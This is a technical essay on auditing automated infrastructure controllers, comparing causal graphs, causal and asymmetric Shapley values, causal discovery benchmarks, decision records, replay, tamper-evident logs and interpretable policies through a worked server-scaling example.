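SHAP values don't show what caused a controller's inputs, such as the surge that produced a backlog, or what happened to the controller's proposal afterwards. Causal graphs might show both, but engineers use the term for three different diagrams, and each leaves out something an auditor may need.

### Three diagrams with the same name

A graph of the plant covers the equipment and its workload. It could have an arrow from the surge to the backlog and another from the backlog to slow responses. It could show why there was a backlog, but it does not include the controller or its power cap.

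In a graph of the decision software, arrows run from the surge and backlog readings to the proposed action, and from the proposed action and the power cap to the executed action. The graph could explain why the cluster ran 12 servers instead of 16, but it can't explain how the backlog arose because it begins with the readings.

A graph of expected effects shows what should follow from an action. For example, starting servers shortens the queue, a shorter queue speeds up responses, and faster responses raise the reward. The graph could explain the action's purpose, but the expected effects may never have occurred.

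| Graph | Question it can answer | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Plant | Why was there a backlog? | The controller and its rules |
| Decision software | Why did 12 servers run and not 16? | How the surge and backlog arose |
| Expected effects | What was the purpose of starting servers? | What actually followed, and usually the rules |

A causal graph can describe the plant or the decision software, so an operator who attaches one to a decision log has to specify which it is. An engineer can also join the two graphs, because conditions in the plant determine the readings the software receives.

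### Questions about one past decision

The computer scientist Judea Pearl distinguishes three kinds of question, each requiring more detailed knowledge than the last. Questions of association are about how often things occur together, such as how many backlogs fell on days with a surge, and an analyst can answer them from logs. Questions of intervention are about what would happen if someone changed something, such as how often backlogs would occur if the operator turned away extra customers. Pearl writes this intervention as do(*s* = 0), to distinguish setting a value from observing it. Counterfactual questions are about a case that has already happened, such as whether today's backlog would have occurred without today's surge.

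An auditor's questions are usually counterfactual, and neither arrows nor experiments are always enough to answer them. Suppose two plants each have an arrow from surge to backlog, but different mixes of days:

| How the queue behaves that day | Plant A | Plant B |
|---|---|---|
| Backlog only if there is a surge | 2 days in 4 | 3 days in 4 |
| Backlog with or without a surge | 1 day in 4 | never |
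| No backlog with or without a surge | 1 day in 4 | never |
| Backlog only if there is no surge | never | 1 day in 4 |

The last row could describe a day when a surge switches on spare machines that clear an old queue. If engineers created surges on randomly chosen days, both plants would have a backlog on three in four of those days. If they prevented surges instead, both would have one on one day in four. Suppose a surge and a backlog have both occurred today. In plant B, the backlog would certainly not have formed without the surge. In plant A, the chance that it would not have formed is two in three, because today might be a day when the queue backs up with or without a surge.

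To settle the question, the auditor needs a structural causal model, which adds an equation for each variable. Let *m* be 1 when maintenance is holding up the queue and 0 otherwise. A model for the server example could be:

- backlog: *b* = max(*s*, *m*)
- proposed action: *p* = 10 + 4*s* + 2*b*
- executed action: *a* = min(*p*, 12)

The auditor first uses the records to establish today's background conditions, which here are a surge and no maintenance. She then sets *s* to 0, keeps the equations unchanged and recalculates everything that depends on *s*. The backlog disappears, the controller proposes 10 servers, and 10 run. If nobody recorded *m*, she can't infer it from the backlog, because a surge produces a backlog whatever the value of *m*. She then can't tell whether the answer is 10 or 12.

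### Three ways to credit the surge

*Causal Shapley Values* builds such knowledge into Shapley's formula by changing the function *v*:

*v*(S) = E[ *f*(*X*) | do(*X*ₛ = *x*ₛ) ]

The inputs outside S now take the values they would have if someone set the inputs in S. In the server example without the cap, with the quiet day as the reference, setting nothing gives 10 servers. Setting the surge gives 16, because the surge also produces a backlog. Setting the backlog alone gives 12, because a backlog does not produce a surge. The surge therefore adds 6 if it comes first and 4 if it comes second, an average of 5. The backlog adds 2 if it comes first and 0 if it comes second, an average of 1.

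The method can split each value into a direct and an indirect effect. Of the 5 servers attributed to the surge, 4 come directly from the surge reading and 1 comes through the backlog. The indirect effect of 1 server is the average of 2 servers in one order and none in the other.

Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, keep only the orders in which known causes come before their effects. That leaves one order here, so the surge gets 6 and the backlog gets 0. This restriction gives up Shapley's symmetry axiom. They argue that when two inputs carry the same information, a user may want to credit the one that caused the other. They also allow effects to be placed before causes, to emphasise the immediate cause.

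| Method | Surge | Backlog | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain SHAP | 4 | 2 | How much did each reading add in the controller's formula? |
| Causal Shapley values | 5 | 1 | How much does bringing about each condition add, averaged over which comes first? |
| Asymmetric Shapley values | 6 | 0 | How much did the surge add with everything it set off, and how much did the backlog add beyond that? |

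An engineer who suspects a faulty queue sensor needs the plain values, because the controller uses the sensor's reading. A manager deciding whether to pay customers to spread out their demand would learn more from the asymmetric values, 6 and 0. But an operator who would rather blame customers than a slow queue also has a reason to choose the asymmetric values.

Tracing causes backwards can reveal an influence that plain SHAP understates. Frye and colleagues trained a neural network on census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. Sex had a fairly small Shapley value but the largest asymmetric Shapley value, because it helped predict marital status, occupation and working hours, which the network also used. In a data centre, outdoor temperature could affect a model's output through other readings in the same way.

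However, asymmetric values can change when the user adds an arrow that has no effect. *Causal Shapley Values* gives the example of a model with two inputs, each 0 or 1, that outputs 1 when exactly one input is 1. If the inputs are independent, each gets a value of 1/4 when the output is 1. If the user adds an arrow of zero strength between them, the asymmetric values become 0 and 1/2, although neither the model nor the data has changed. The software can't prevent this because it takes the graph from the user. *shapr* (2025), a package that computes both asymmetric and causal Shapley values, requires the user to supply the causal order. For causal Shapley values, the user must also specify which groups of inputs share a hidden cause.

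### The surge under the power cap

The power cap changes the answers. If an engineer alters one reading at a time and runs the controller again, the cluster always runs 12 servers:

| Change | Backlog in the plant | Proposed action | Executed action |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | yes | 16 | 12 |
| Surge reading set to 0 | yes | 12 | 12 |
| Backlog reading set to 0 | yes | 14 | 12 |
| No surge in the plant | no | 10 | 10 |
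| Power cap removed | yes | 16 | 16 |

Without the surge, there would have been no backlog, and the cluster would have run 10 servers instead of 12. The surge is therefore a but-for cause of the cluster running 12 servers, meaning a cause without which the result would not have happened. Tests that change one reading at a time miss this because they leave the backlog in place. The earlier answer, that the cluster would still have run 12 servers without the surge, is correct only if the backlog would have been there anyway.

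A what-if answer should therefore specify whether it changes a reading or the plant itself, because the two need different evidence. Rerunning the controller shows how it responds to a changed reading, but only knowledge of the plant can show that the backlog would have disappeared.

Causal Shapley values don't help much here because they are 1 and 1 for the executed action, the same as the plain SHAP values. Asymmetric Shapley values are 2 and 0, which match the but-for answer.

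### When more than one cause was enough

The but-for test itself fails when several causes would each have been enough to produce the outcome. Suppose that maintenance was also holding up the queue today. Either the surge or the maintenance alone would have caused a backlog, and 12 servers would have run. Neither is therefore a but-for cause, although the cluster would have run only 10 servers without either of them.

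Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed a definition of actual causation, meaning what caused a particular outcome, that can handle such cases. In a version that Halpern published in 2015, a set of facts caused an outcome if:

- the facts and the outcome all occurred;
- changing the facts would have changed the outcome, if necessary while holding some other variables at the values they actually had;
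- no smaller part of the set would have been enough.

Changing both the surge and the maintenance brings the cluster down from 12 servers to 10, but changing only one does not. The two together are therefore a cause of the cluster having 12 servers, and each is part of that cause.

Holding other variables at their actual values matters when one cause produces an effect that another would otherwise have produced. Suppose the software applies the power cap and then a cooling limit, both 12 servers. The cap reduces the count from 16 to 12, so the cooling step removes none. Without the cap, the cooling step would have removed the four servers, so the cap fails the but-for test. Under Halpern's definition, an auditor may hold fixed the fact that the cooling step removed nothing. With that held fixed, 16 servers would have run without the cap, so the cap caused the reduction and the cooling limit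 did not.

This result matches what the software did, but it depends on the form of the equations. If a single equation takes the smallest of the proposal, the cap and the cooling limit, the order of the steps is lost and the two limits become joint causes. An auditor should insist that the equations follow the steps in the code.

### Where the plant graph comes from

Someone with access to the decision software's code can read the software's graph from it. The plant has no code, so either engineers draw its graph from what they know, or software infers it from measurements, a method called causal discovery. For example, the widely used PC algorithm tests which variables are still related once others are known. It removes the links that the data don't support, then applies rules to work out the direction of some of the remaining links.

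Data often can't determine which way an arrow should point, because different graphs can imply the same pattern of dependence and independence among the variables. Such graphs are called Markov equivalent. If surges and backlogs always occur together, for example, an arrow in either direction fits the data. An arrow from backlog to surge is quite plausible, because slow responses can make customers' software repeat its requests, which raises demand. A hidden common cause would also fit, such as a marketing campaign that brings in customers and also starts large overnight jobs that fill the queue.

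*Causal Shapley Values* makes this point with four graphs that share the same data but lead to different attributions. The proposal of 16 servers shows how much depends on the choice:

| Graph | Surge | Backlog |
|---|---|---|
| Surge causes backlog | 5 | 1 |
| Backlog causes surge | 2 | 4 |
| A hidden factor causes both | 4 | 2 |

More days of the same data would not show which row is right. Event times can help, but they can also mislead. If the campaign brings in customers at nine and the jobs start at ten, the surge will seem to have caused the backlog. *TimeGraph* (2025), a set of artificial benchmarks for causal discovery, describes unmeasured common causes as a fundamental challenge.

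Discovery methods such as PC also assume faithfulness, which means that variables are independent only where the graph implies it. This assumption fails when two effects exactly cancel, and a good controller is designed to produce such cancellation. Suppose the temperature in a hall is 20 degrees plus the heat from the servers minus the cooling, and the controller always sets the cooling equal to the heat. The temperature stays at 20, so it has no relation to heat or cooling in the logs. Discovery software would remove the arrows from heat and cooling to temperature, although switching off the cooling would overheat the hall.

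Feedback causes another problem. A controller that adds servers when responses slow down will produce logs in which slow responses and large numbers of servers go together, so a careless analyst could conclude that extra servers slow the system down. Many algorithms also forbid loops, in which servers affect response times and response times affect servers. Treating the measurements from each time step as separate variables removes the loop, but only if measurements are recorded at least as often as the controller acts. If the controller acts every second and the log has one entry every 30 seconds, the loop remains within each interval.

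Unlike climate researchers, operators can address hidden causes by making small random changes to a setting, within the rules, and recording what follows. A random change doesn't depend on demand or response times, so it can't share a hidden cause with them.

### How often discovery software finds the right graph

To measure the accuracy of causal discovery, researchers need systems whose true graph they already know. Rivers are one of the few natural examples, because water flows downstream. In *CausalRivers*, Stein, Shadaydeh and colleagues (2025) collected flow measurements every 15 minutes from 666 stations in eastern Germany and 494 in Bavaria, and built the true graphs from maps and other records. They found that simple strategies could be robust where many causal discovery methods performed poorly. One such strategy assumes that a smaller river flows into a larger one, a fact that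 general software doesn't have. An engineer's knowledge of the plant might beat an algorithm in the same way.

The evidence closest to infrastructure controllers comes from microservices, which are applications made of many small programs that call one another. Pham, Ha and Zhang (2024), in *Root Cause Analysis for Microservices based on Causal Inference*, tested nine discovery methods on simulated data. They scored each with F1, which combines precision (the share of reported arrows that are correct) and recall (the share of true arrows that the software found):

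F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A perfect graph scores 1. The table gives the range of the best scores over three simulators:

| Size of graph | Best F1 | Best F1 if direction is ignored |
|---|---|---|
| 10 variables | 0.36 to 0.54 | 0.59 to 0.76 |
| 50 variables | 0.30 to 0.38 | 0.46 to 0.48 |

If precision and recall are equal, a score of 0.38 means that 62 per cent of the reported arrows are wrong and 62 per cent of the true ones are missing. The lowest score was 0.04. Adjusting the settings sometimes helped with small graphs, but it lowered the PC algorithm's score on one of the larger graphs from 0.38 to 0.31. An auditor who received a 50-variable graph made this way could not rely on any particular arrow.

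A poor graph might still be good enough to find a fault. Pham and colleagues therefore also tested 21 methods of root-cause analysis, including some that use no graph, on simulated data and on three demonstration applications in which researchers had caused faults on purpose. They measured how often the faulty service was among a method's top *k* suspects and averaged this over *k* from 1 to 5. Most methods that learned a graph with a standard algorithm and then searched it for the culprit did about as well as random choice. These are some of the results for overloaded processors in the largest application, which has 64 services:

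| Method | Uses a causal graph | Exact time of failure given | Time given 60 seconds late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | no | 0.07 | not applicable |
| RCD | yes | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| CIRCA | yes | 0.66 | 0 |
| NSigma | no | 0.81 | 0.03 |
| BARO | no | 0.90 | 0.81 |

BARO and NSigma only compare measurements before and after the failure. Graphs did better in a smaller application with 12 services, where the graph-based method CausalRCA matched BARO's score of 0.97. Speed is another obstacle, since going from 10 to 50 variables made discovering the graph between seven and several thousand times slower.

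*RCAEval* (2024) is a public benchmark for this line of work, with 735 failures of 11 types. *Graph-Free Root Cause Analysis* (Pham, 2026) used those failures to compare how often each method ranked the faulty service first. Four methods that were given the real dependencies between services did so in 5 to 10 per cent of cases, although one ran on only 239 cases. Methods that learned a graph did so in 9 to 56 per cent. Pham's own method, which uses no graph, did so in 68 per cent. It looks for a service whose internal readings, such as memory use, and external readings, such as response time, are both abnormal. If a service is affected only by another service's fault, just its external readings should be abnormal.

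Pham chose the method's settings on the same 735 failures, so the 68 per cent figure may be somewhat high. Some of the results favour graphs. The best learned-graph method, CIRCA, was right in 56 per cent of cases, while BARO's top suspect was right in only 19 per cent. Also, some of the methods that were given the real dependencies failed partly because they gave many abnormal services the same score, a problem that a correct graph can't fix.

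*Does Graph Structure Earn Its Place in Microservice Root-Cause Analysis?* (Buljić, 2026) isolated the value of the graph more carefully. Buljić trained a neural network to rank suspects using links between services, then trained the same network with only the links removed. On systems like those in training, it scored 0.867 with the links and 0.862 without them, a difference well within the noise. He also built a ranker that used no measurements, only a record of which services had been faulty in the training cases. It scored 0.488, because the benchmark causes faults in only five services per system. On unfamiliar systems, its score fell to 0.192. Buljić tested graph neural networks, not causal discovery, but the result is a reason for caution about any method that learns from this benchmark's past failures.

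Other researchers report better results for causal methods. *DynaCausal* (2025) presents a method that learns how causal relations change over time. The method's top suspect was correct more often than the best competing system's, by 31 percentage points on one dataset and 18 on another. But the systems differ in many ways, so the comparison doesn't establish that the causal part caused the improvement. Pham's doctoral thesis, *Anomaly Detection and Root Cause Analysis for Microservice Systems* (2026), still describes the practical effectiveness of causal methods as unclear.

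A method could score perfectly on these benchmarks and still not show whether a rule had changed the controller's proposal, because the benchmarks cover only the plant.

### Causal explanations of learned controllers

*Causal versus Marginal Shapley Values for Robotic Lever Manipulation* (Remman, Strümke and Lekkas, 2021) applies causal Shapley values to a neural network that controls a robotic arm as it pushes or pulls a lever to a target angle. The network receives eight inputs, including the arm's joint angles, the distance to the lever and the lever's current angle. The paper compares causal SHAP with KernelSHAP at three moments, when the arm is pushing, grasping and pulling the lever.

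Causal SHAP generally gave more credit to the joint angles, while KernelSHAP gave more to the distances. This is consistent with the graph, since the joint angles determine the position of the end of the arm. At the moment of grasping, though, causal SHAP ranked the lever's angle last overall. Remman and colleagues found this curious, because grasping the lever requires information about its position. They suggest that the method moved some of the credit to inputs earlier in the causal order.

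The researchers drew the graph by hand and acknowledge that it contains arrows they know or suspect are wrong. The target angle doesn't affect any other input, but the software required a place for it in the order, so they put it first. The order also implied that the joints affect the gripper, because the software couldn't represent two inputs that affect a third without affecting each other. The researchers conclude that causal knowledge can bring explanations closer to human intuition, but they didn't test the explanations on users or check whether changing the highly ranked inputs changed the arm's movements. The explanations' agreement with intuition is weak evidence because the researchers supplied the graph themselves.

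*Explainable Reinforcement Learning through a Causal Lens* (Madumal, Miller and colleagues, 2020) uses a graph of expected effects instead. Its action influence models attach actions to the arrows, so an arrow from the number of servers to the length of the queue might be labelled "start servers". People draw the graph, and the software learns the equations that predict the effects while the controller trains. To explain an action, the software follows the arrows from the action to the reward. To explain why the controller did not take another action, it compares the predicted effects of the two. For the server controller, it might report that starting two servers would shorten the queue and speed up responses, while waiting would leave the queue unchanged.

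In a test of the explanations, 120 people watched software play the strategy game *StarCraft II*. Those given causal explanations predicted the software's behaviour better than those given either of two other kinds, and they were more satisfied. Predicting behaviour is a much better test of an explanation than asking whether it seems sensible. However, the neural network that chooses the actions doesn't use the action influence model. The explanation gives a purpose that fits the action's likely effects, but the network may have chosen the action because of something the graph omits.

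*CausalXRL*, from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, also converts a controller's behaviour into cause-and-effect graphs, both for its overall strategy and for single decisions. The paper reports faithful explanations on standard reinforcement learning tasks. In a separate study, experienced players of a strategy game found the graphs useful for inspecting high-level strategies. These results are encouraging for people who debug such software, but an auditor would also need to know how often the graph for a single decision is wrong, and whether it includes rules that the software applies after the controller makes its proposal.

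*Causality aware explainable deep reinforcement learning with adaptive attention mechanisms* (Khan, Loh and colleagues, 2026) makes larger claims for a controller for simulated 6G networks that builds causal graphs while it runs. The paper reports up to 35 per cent less delay and promises "transparent decision traces". But the controller uses the graphs to find and remove inactive inputs, which makes it simpler. The traces come from saliency maps and a related method that passes credit backwards through the neural network's layers, so the causal graphs don't make the traces causal. Atrey and colleagues found saliency maps unreliable for explaining game-playing software.

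### An auditable plan for production surges

*Auditable Surge Planning* (Lakhanpal and Patnala, 2025) comes closer to what an auditor could use. It describes software that decides which products should get a surge, a short burst of extra factory output. The data cover 2,104 products over 243 days and include 17,632 surges. Factories often start a surge when demand changes, so simply comparing days with and without surges would mislead. The software therefore weights each day to make the two groups similar in their recorded conditions. It estimates that a surge lowers the share of orders delivered by 2.6 percentage points on the same day but raises it by 5.8 points within a week. It then picks the products with the largest cautiously estimated benefits, within a limit on working hours.

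Lakhanpal and Patnala call the plan auditable because experts can inspect every intermediate result, including the weights and the uncertainty of each estimate. Access to these results does help readers trace errors. The paper's introduction credits the plan with a gain of 5.8 points over the factory's existing method, but its comparison of the two gives gains of 5.4 for the plan and 0.8 for the existing method. The other tables show that 5.8 is the estimated effect of a surge, not the plan's advantage over the existing method.

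The graph contributes less than the word "causal" might suggest. It connects products that share a production line, a storage site or a product group, and its links have no direction. The causal conclusions rest on assumptions, chiefly that no unrecorded factor influences both surges and deliveries, and that surges affect other products only along the links. Lakhanpal and Patnala state these assumptions and describe how they could fail, for example if overtime goes unlogged or lorries serve several factories. They calculate that the estimated benefit stays above zero if hidden factors multiply or divide the odds of a surge by no more than 1.35. All the results come from past records, and no factory has yet followed the plan.

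A factory manager could use the recorded estimates and the limit on working hours to see why a product did not get a surge. The selection step is simple enough to repeat by hand, since it ranks the products by benefit per hour and picks from the top until the hours run out.

### Assumptions that others can challenge

Supporters of causal graphs can accept that software often draws them badly. Arana-Catania, Sonee and Khan (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement and Causal Learning for Improving Trust to 6G Stakeholders*, object that most explanation methods focus on correlation and neglect causation. Anyone who explains why something happened relies on assumptions about causes, and a person who draws a graph has to write them down. For this reason, Kareem and Çeliktaş want institutions to publish their graphs in advance. Frye and colleagues add that the graph need not be complete. A user who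 knows only that one input comes before the others can use that knowledge and treat the other inputs equally.

The server example supports this argument. Suppose the operator publishes a graph in which surges cause backlogs. A customer can object that slow responses make software repeat its requests, so the arrow should point the other way. Everyone can see that reversing the arrow would change the attributions from 5 and 1 to 2 and 4. The operator can test the objection by switching off repeated requests for a random sample of customers. If the operator had published only the SHAP values of 4 and 2, the customer would have had no causal claim to dispute.

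But people tend to challenge the arrows they can see, even though a missing arrow is often the stronger assumption. It rules out an effect, whereas a drawn arrow allows for an effect of any size, including none. In Kareem and Çeliktaş's experiment, leaving out one arrow was enough to hide the discrimination. Similarly, if an operator publishes a plant graph without the power cap, customers who don't know about the cap won't know to object.

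How easy it is to settle a dispute also depends on what the graph describes. If the operator and the auditor disagree about an arrow in the graph of the decision software, they can change the reading or the cap and rerun the code. Settling a disagreement about the plant may require an experiment on equipment that customers are using, and the results still may not show what would have happened on the day in question.

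## Records, replay and direct questioning of the controller

An auditor can settle a dispute about the decision software by running it again, but only if the operator kept a record of what the software received and which version was running. Such a record needs no attributions. For the day of the twelve servers, it could look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Time of decision | 14:03:00 |
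| Inputs as read | surge 1 (measured at 14:02:40), backlog 1 (measured at 14:02:55) |
| Control-policy version | 4.2 |
| Random seed | 7319 (no effect here, since the formula makes no random choices) |
| Proposed action | 16 servers |
| Rule | power cap, version 3: at most 12 servers |
| Effect of the rule | binding: 16 servers without it |
| Executed action | 12 servers, confirmed by the cluster at 14:03:20 |
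| Human approval | none needed |

This record passes the reconstruction test, and the line on the rule's effect covers the binding rule. The software can fill in that line by applying the rules again without the cap.

The record needs the version of the cap that applied at the time, because a manager may have raised it since. In Cruzes's design, each reading also carries its source and a flag showing whether a sensor measured it recently, a forecast supplied it or the software substituted a cautious figure. An auditor who found that the software had substituted the backlog figure would examine the sensor before blaming the controller.

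The record of the executed action should come from the equipment, not from the program that gave the order. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) has each enforcing component report whether it carried out its instruction, and also records the specific rule clauses that produced the decision. The log in *Faramesh* (2026) holds authorisations but not their effects, so it could show that the software allowed 12 servers to start, but not that all 12 did.

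Records can also omit how a decision was made. In the tests behind *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026), a program extracted each decision from a language model's output and filled in a default when it found no valid one. For compliance cases, the default was "investigate". The stored records don't distinguish these defaults from the model's choices. A server controller that falls back to 12 after a timeout would cause the same confusion unless the record marked the fallback.

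When a controller chooses among several options, the record should include the ones it rejected. *Brain API* (Chernov, 2026) proposes a record of the rule versions, the circumstances, every candidate and the reasons for each rejection. These records contained the answers to all six of Chernov's audit questions, while the log of a system that only admits or refuses a single proposal contained the answers to two. Chernov wrote the questions himself, so the score doesn't show how useful the records would be to another auditor. The more useful result is that every decision in the test could be re-derived from its record alone. The tests covered how the software applied rules and selected an option, but not how it ranked the permitted options, which is often the part of an infrastructure decision that needs explaining.

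### Replay and what defeats it

To replay the decision, the auditor loads version 4.2, enters a surge and a backlog, and checks that the proposal is 16. She then applies version 3 of the cap and gets 12. She should compare both numbers with the record, because a wrong version that proposed 14 would also be capped at 12.

Replay fails if the controller used information that nobody logged. Many controllers store information from earlier steps, for instance to avoid starting and stopping the same server every minute. If this one waits ten minutes after each change, the same surge and backlog can result in a change to 16 servers at one moment and no change at another. The record must then include the timer's value, or the auditor must start the replay from a point where she knows the controller's full state.

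Hardware can produce slightly different results from identical inputs. Graphics processors add many numbers in parallel, and the order of the additions can vary between runs. With rounding to three digits, 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 gives 100 if the processor adds from left to right, because rounding removes each 0.4, but 101 if it adds the two small numbers first. Such differences usually don't matter, but they can reverse a decision when two actions have almost the same score. Operators can force a fixed order of calculation, which usually slows it down, or log the scores so that the auditor can recognise a near tie.

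If a controller keeps learning after the decision, today's copy may no longer propose 16. The operator has to save the network's weights at each update, or save a starting copy together with all the data and random seeds used to update it.

Replays can mislead when telemetry arrives late or is corrected. Suppose the queue sensor wrongly reported no backlog at 14:03, and a technician corrected the database at 14:10. The controller originally proposed 14 servers, but a replay from the corrected database gives 16, so the auditor may suspect a software fault that doesn't exist. The operator needs to keep the original reading alongside the correction.

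Controllers that use a language model are harder to replay because the model can answer the same request differently each time. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) describes a system that records language models as they use tools. In one of its four replay modes, the system plays back the model's stored answers instead of calling the model again. This worked in all ten test scenarios, but only two of ten tasks that used tools ran to the end, because the system didn't play back the tools' answers.

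Playing back stored answers can reproduce a decision but can't show what the model would do with different inputs. If the auditor removes the surge, there is no stored answer to the new request. She has to run the model live, repeat the request many times and report how often each action comes out.

### Evidence that nobody changed the log

An operator could alter a record before the auditor arrives. Tamper-evident logs make this detectable by storing in each record a hash of the previous one. A hash is a short code computed from a record's contents, and it changes if anyone edits them. If someone changes the proposal in record 500 from 16 to 12, that record's hash no longer matches the one stored in record 501.

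This check can miss two kinds of tampering. Someone who controls the whole log can edit record 500 and recompute every later hash. Someone can also delete the latest records, because the shortened chain is still consistent. *PerceptFence* (2026) acknowledges that its own checking function accepts a log with its end cut off, and even an empty log. To close both gaps, the operator can regularly deposit the latest hash with an outsider. Cruzes suggests a ledger shared by several operators and regulators, which would hold only hashes and a few identifying details.

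Seyedkazemi Ardebili points out that whoever holds the signing key can still sign a false record, and no later check of the signature will reveal it. Replay can detect some false records. If the operator records the true inputs but a false proposal of 12, the auditor's run gives 16. If the operator also changes the inputs to show a backlog without a surge, the run gives 12 and matches the record. The auditor then needs evidence from outside the controller, such as customers' own records of their requests that afternoon.

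Rules are the easiest part to verify this way. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (2026) describes a design in which outside sources sign the facts a decision depends on, and fixed code applies the rules to them. A third party can check the signatures, apply the rules again and follow the chain of hashes. An operator of the server cluster could have the power company sign the meter readings, so that the operator would have fewer inputs it could invent.

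### Asking what would have happened

Once replay reproduces the decision, the auditor can change the inputs or the cap and run it again. Raising the cap from 12 to 13 gives 13 servers, so the cap was limiting the cluster. Removing either the surge reading or the backlog reading still gives 12, but removing both gives the usual 10. The readings therefore account for the two extra servers, and either one was enough to add them.

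Bilodeau and colleagues recommend this kind of repeated querying once the question is defined. In their experiments, they established the correct answers by making 20 copies of a case for each input, with that input set to a different value in each copy. A case with ten inputs therefore takes 200 runs. Their SHAP settings for tabular data, with 500 coalitions and 100 reference cases, required about 50,000 runs per case.

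They also calculate how many runs a guarantee requires. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether the output changes by at least ε anywhere within a range of width δ, and knows that it cannot change faster than *L* per unit of input. She picks *n* values at random in that range and runs the model on each. If any output differs from today's, the model is sensitive to the input. There are no false alarms, and the chance of detecting a real change is

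1 − (1 − 2ε / *L*δ)ⁿ

The fraction comes from the limit on how fast the output can change. If the output differs by ε at one value, it must differ somewhat at all values within ε/*L* on either side, so a run detects the change if its random value lands in that window. With ε = 0.01, δ = 0.05 and *L* = 1, the chance of this is 0.4 per run, so five runs detect a change 92 per cent of the time.

The number of runs needed rises steeply when several inputs may have to change together. With ten inputs, the chance per run falls to 0.4¹⁰, or about one in 9,500, and a detection rate of 90 per cent takes about 22,000 runs. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate roughly 20,000. The formula underestimates the number of runs if the largest change lies at the edge of the range, because part of the window then falls outside it. Evenly spaced values avoid this problem. In this example, three well-placed values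 per input catch every such change, so one input takes 3 runs and ten inputs take 3¹⁰, or 59,049. That is feasible for a small network, but twenty inputs would take about 3.5 billion runs.

The guarantee also depends on knowing *L*. A controller that works in whole servers has no such limit because its output jumps. Random values can then miss a narrow range in which it behaves differently. Most audit questions are more specific. For example, checking whether 13 servers would have run with a cap of 13 takes one run and needs no assumption about how fast the output can change.

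### Where replay stops

Replay shows how the software would have acted, but not how the plant would have responded. For instance, it can't show that a day without a surge would also have had no backlog.

In a longer replay, only the first changed decision is reliable, because the recording doesn't include that decision's effects. Suppose the auditor raises the cap to 13 at 14:03 and replays the rest of the afternoon. A thirteenth server would have shortened the queue by 14:10, but the recording still contains the old queue, so the controller reacts to a backlog that the extra server might have cleared. For later decisions, she needs a simulator or a causal model of the plant.

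Cruzes's design includes such a simulator, which engineers correct by comparing its predictions with later measurements. An auditor should ask for the prediction errors, especially on days with surges, before relying on the simulator. If its queue predictions are usually off by more than one server can clear, it can't show what difference the thirteenth server would have made.

### Controllers that people can read

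Running a network again and again shows what it does without making it readable. Some researchers therefore copy a trained network into a decision tree, which reaches each action through a series of simple comparisons. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, introduced a widely used method called VIPER. It works in rounds:

1. A controller runs in a simulator and the software records the states it meets. In the first round this is the network, and afterwards it is the latest tree.
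2. The network labels each state with the action it would take there.
3. The software adds these examples to those from earlier rounds and draws a training set from them, favouring states in which a bad choice would be costly.
4. It trains a new tree on that set, and at the end it keeps the best tree from all the rounds.

Step 3 weights each state by the expected return of following the network minus the expected return of taking the worst action. If these returns are 10 and 9 on a quiet day but 10 and 2 in a surge, the weights are 1 and 8, so a surge example is eight times as likely to enter the training set.

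The trees often performed well. For the video game *Pong*, a tree with 769 nodes matched the network's perfect score, while an older method needed 7,967 nodes. On a simulated running robot, a tree with 9,757 nodes scored 4,014 against the network's 4,189, a loss of about 4 per cent. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) objects that people can't work through trees this deep, even though a computer can always list the comparisons behind an action. Smaller trees may be possible, since *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) finds that VIPER doesn't reach the best trade-off between size and performance. *MAVIPER* (2022) extends VIPER to several controllers that act at once.

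A tree is most useful to an auditor if the operator runs it in place of the network. *Interpreting Deep Learning-Based Networking Systems* (2019) converted networks that choose video quality and schedule data-centre traffic into trees that operators could deploy directly. The tree's comparisons are then the actual decision process. Trees are also easier to verify than networks. Bastani and colleagues used a program to search for failures in a 31-node tree for a simplified *Pong*, and found that the paddle could miss a ball that started near the edge of the screen. They added one node and proved that the corrected tree would never lose. The original network didn't fail on that ball, so an auditor who used the tree to study the network would have reported a fault that the network didn't have.

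The same problem arises whenever the network still makes the decisions and the tree is used only to explain them. Suppose the server controller uses its original formula, and a simple tree proposes 14 servers if there is a surge, 12 if there is only a backlog, and 10 otherwise. The tree is wrong only when a surge and a backlog occur together. If that happens on 5 per cent of days, the tree agrees with the controller on the other 95 per cent. But the day under audit is one of the 5 per cent, and the tree proposes 14 servers instead of 16. Audits tend to concern unusual days, for which a copy has the fewest examples to learn from. Comparing executed actions would not reveal the error, because the cap reduces both proposals to 12. But if the auditor used the tree to predict the effect of raising the cap to 16, she would expect 14 servers when 16 would run.

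How often a copy agrees with the controller can also be a poor guide to how well it performs. Bastani and colleagues prove this with a corridor that has a large prize near the left end and a slightly smaller one at the right end. To reach the large prize, the controller must go left and turn down at the correct point. With 20 moves, a copy that always goes left agrees with the best controller on 19 of them, but it misses the turn and scores nothing. A copy that always goes right agrees on only one move, yet scores more than 59 out of a possible 60. An auditor should therefore run both the copy and the original on the disputed case and on each what-if question, and rely on the original wherever they differ.

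### A network that reports its own weights

Nowosadko, Ruggeri and Terra (2025), in *Self-Explaining Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Network Resource Allocation*, avoid a separate copy by changing the network itself. Their controller decides which of three base stations a phone should connect to or leave, using 13 inputs such as signal strength and each station's load. It computes a score for each action as

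*f*(*x*) = θ(*x*) · *x* + *b*

which means that it multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and adds a constant. A neural network chooses the weights θ afresh for every state. The operator can log them with the decision, and they are part of the calculation that produced it.

This controller performed almost as well as an ordinary network. Over 15 simulated episodes, its average return was 1.780, compared with 1.803 for the ordinary network and 1.428 for the best hand-written procedure. The difference between the two networks is much smaller than the reported spread of about 0.24. To make the weights easier to interpret, the researchers penalised them during training for changing quickly between similar states. Returns fell as this penalty increased.

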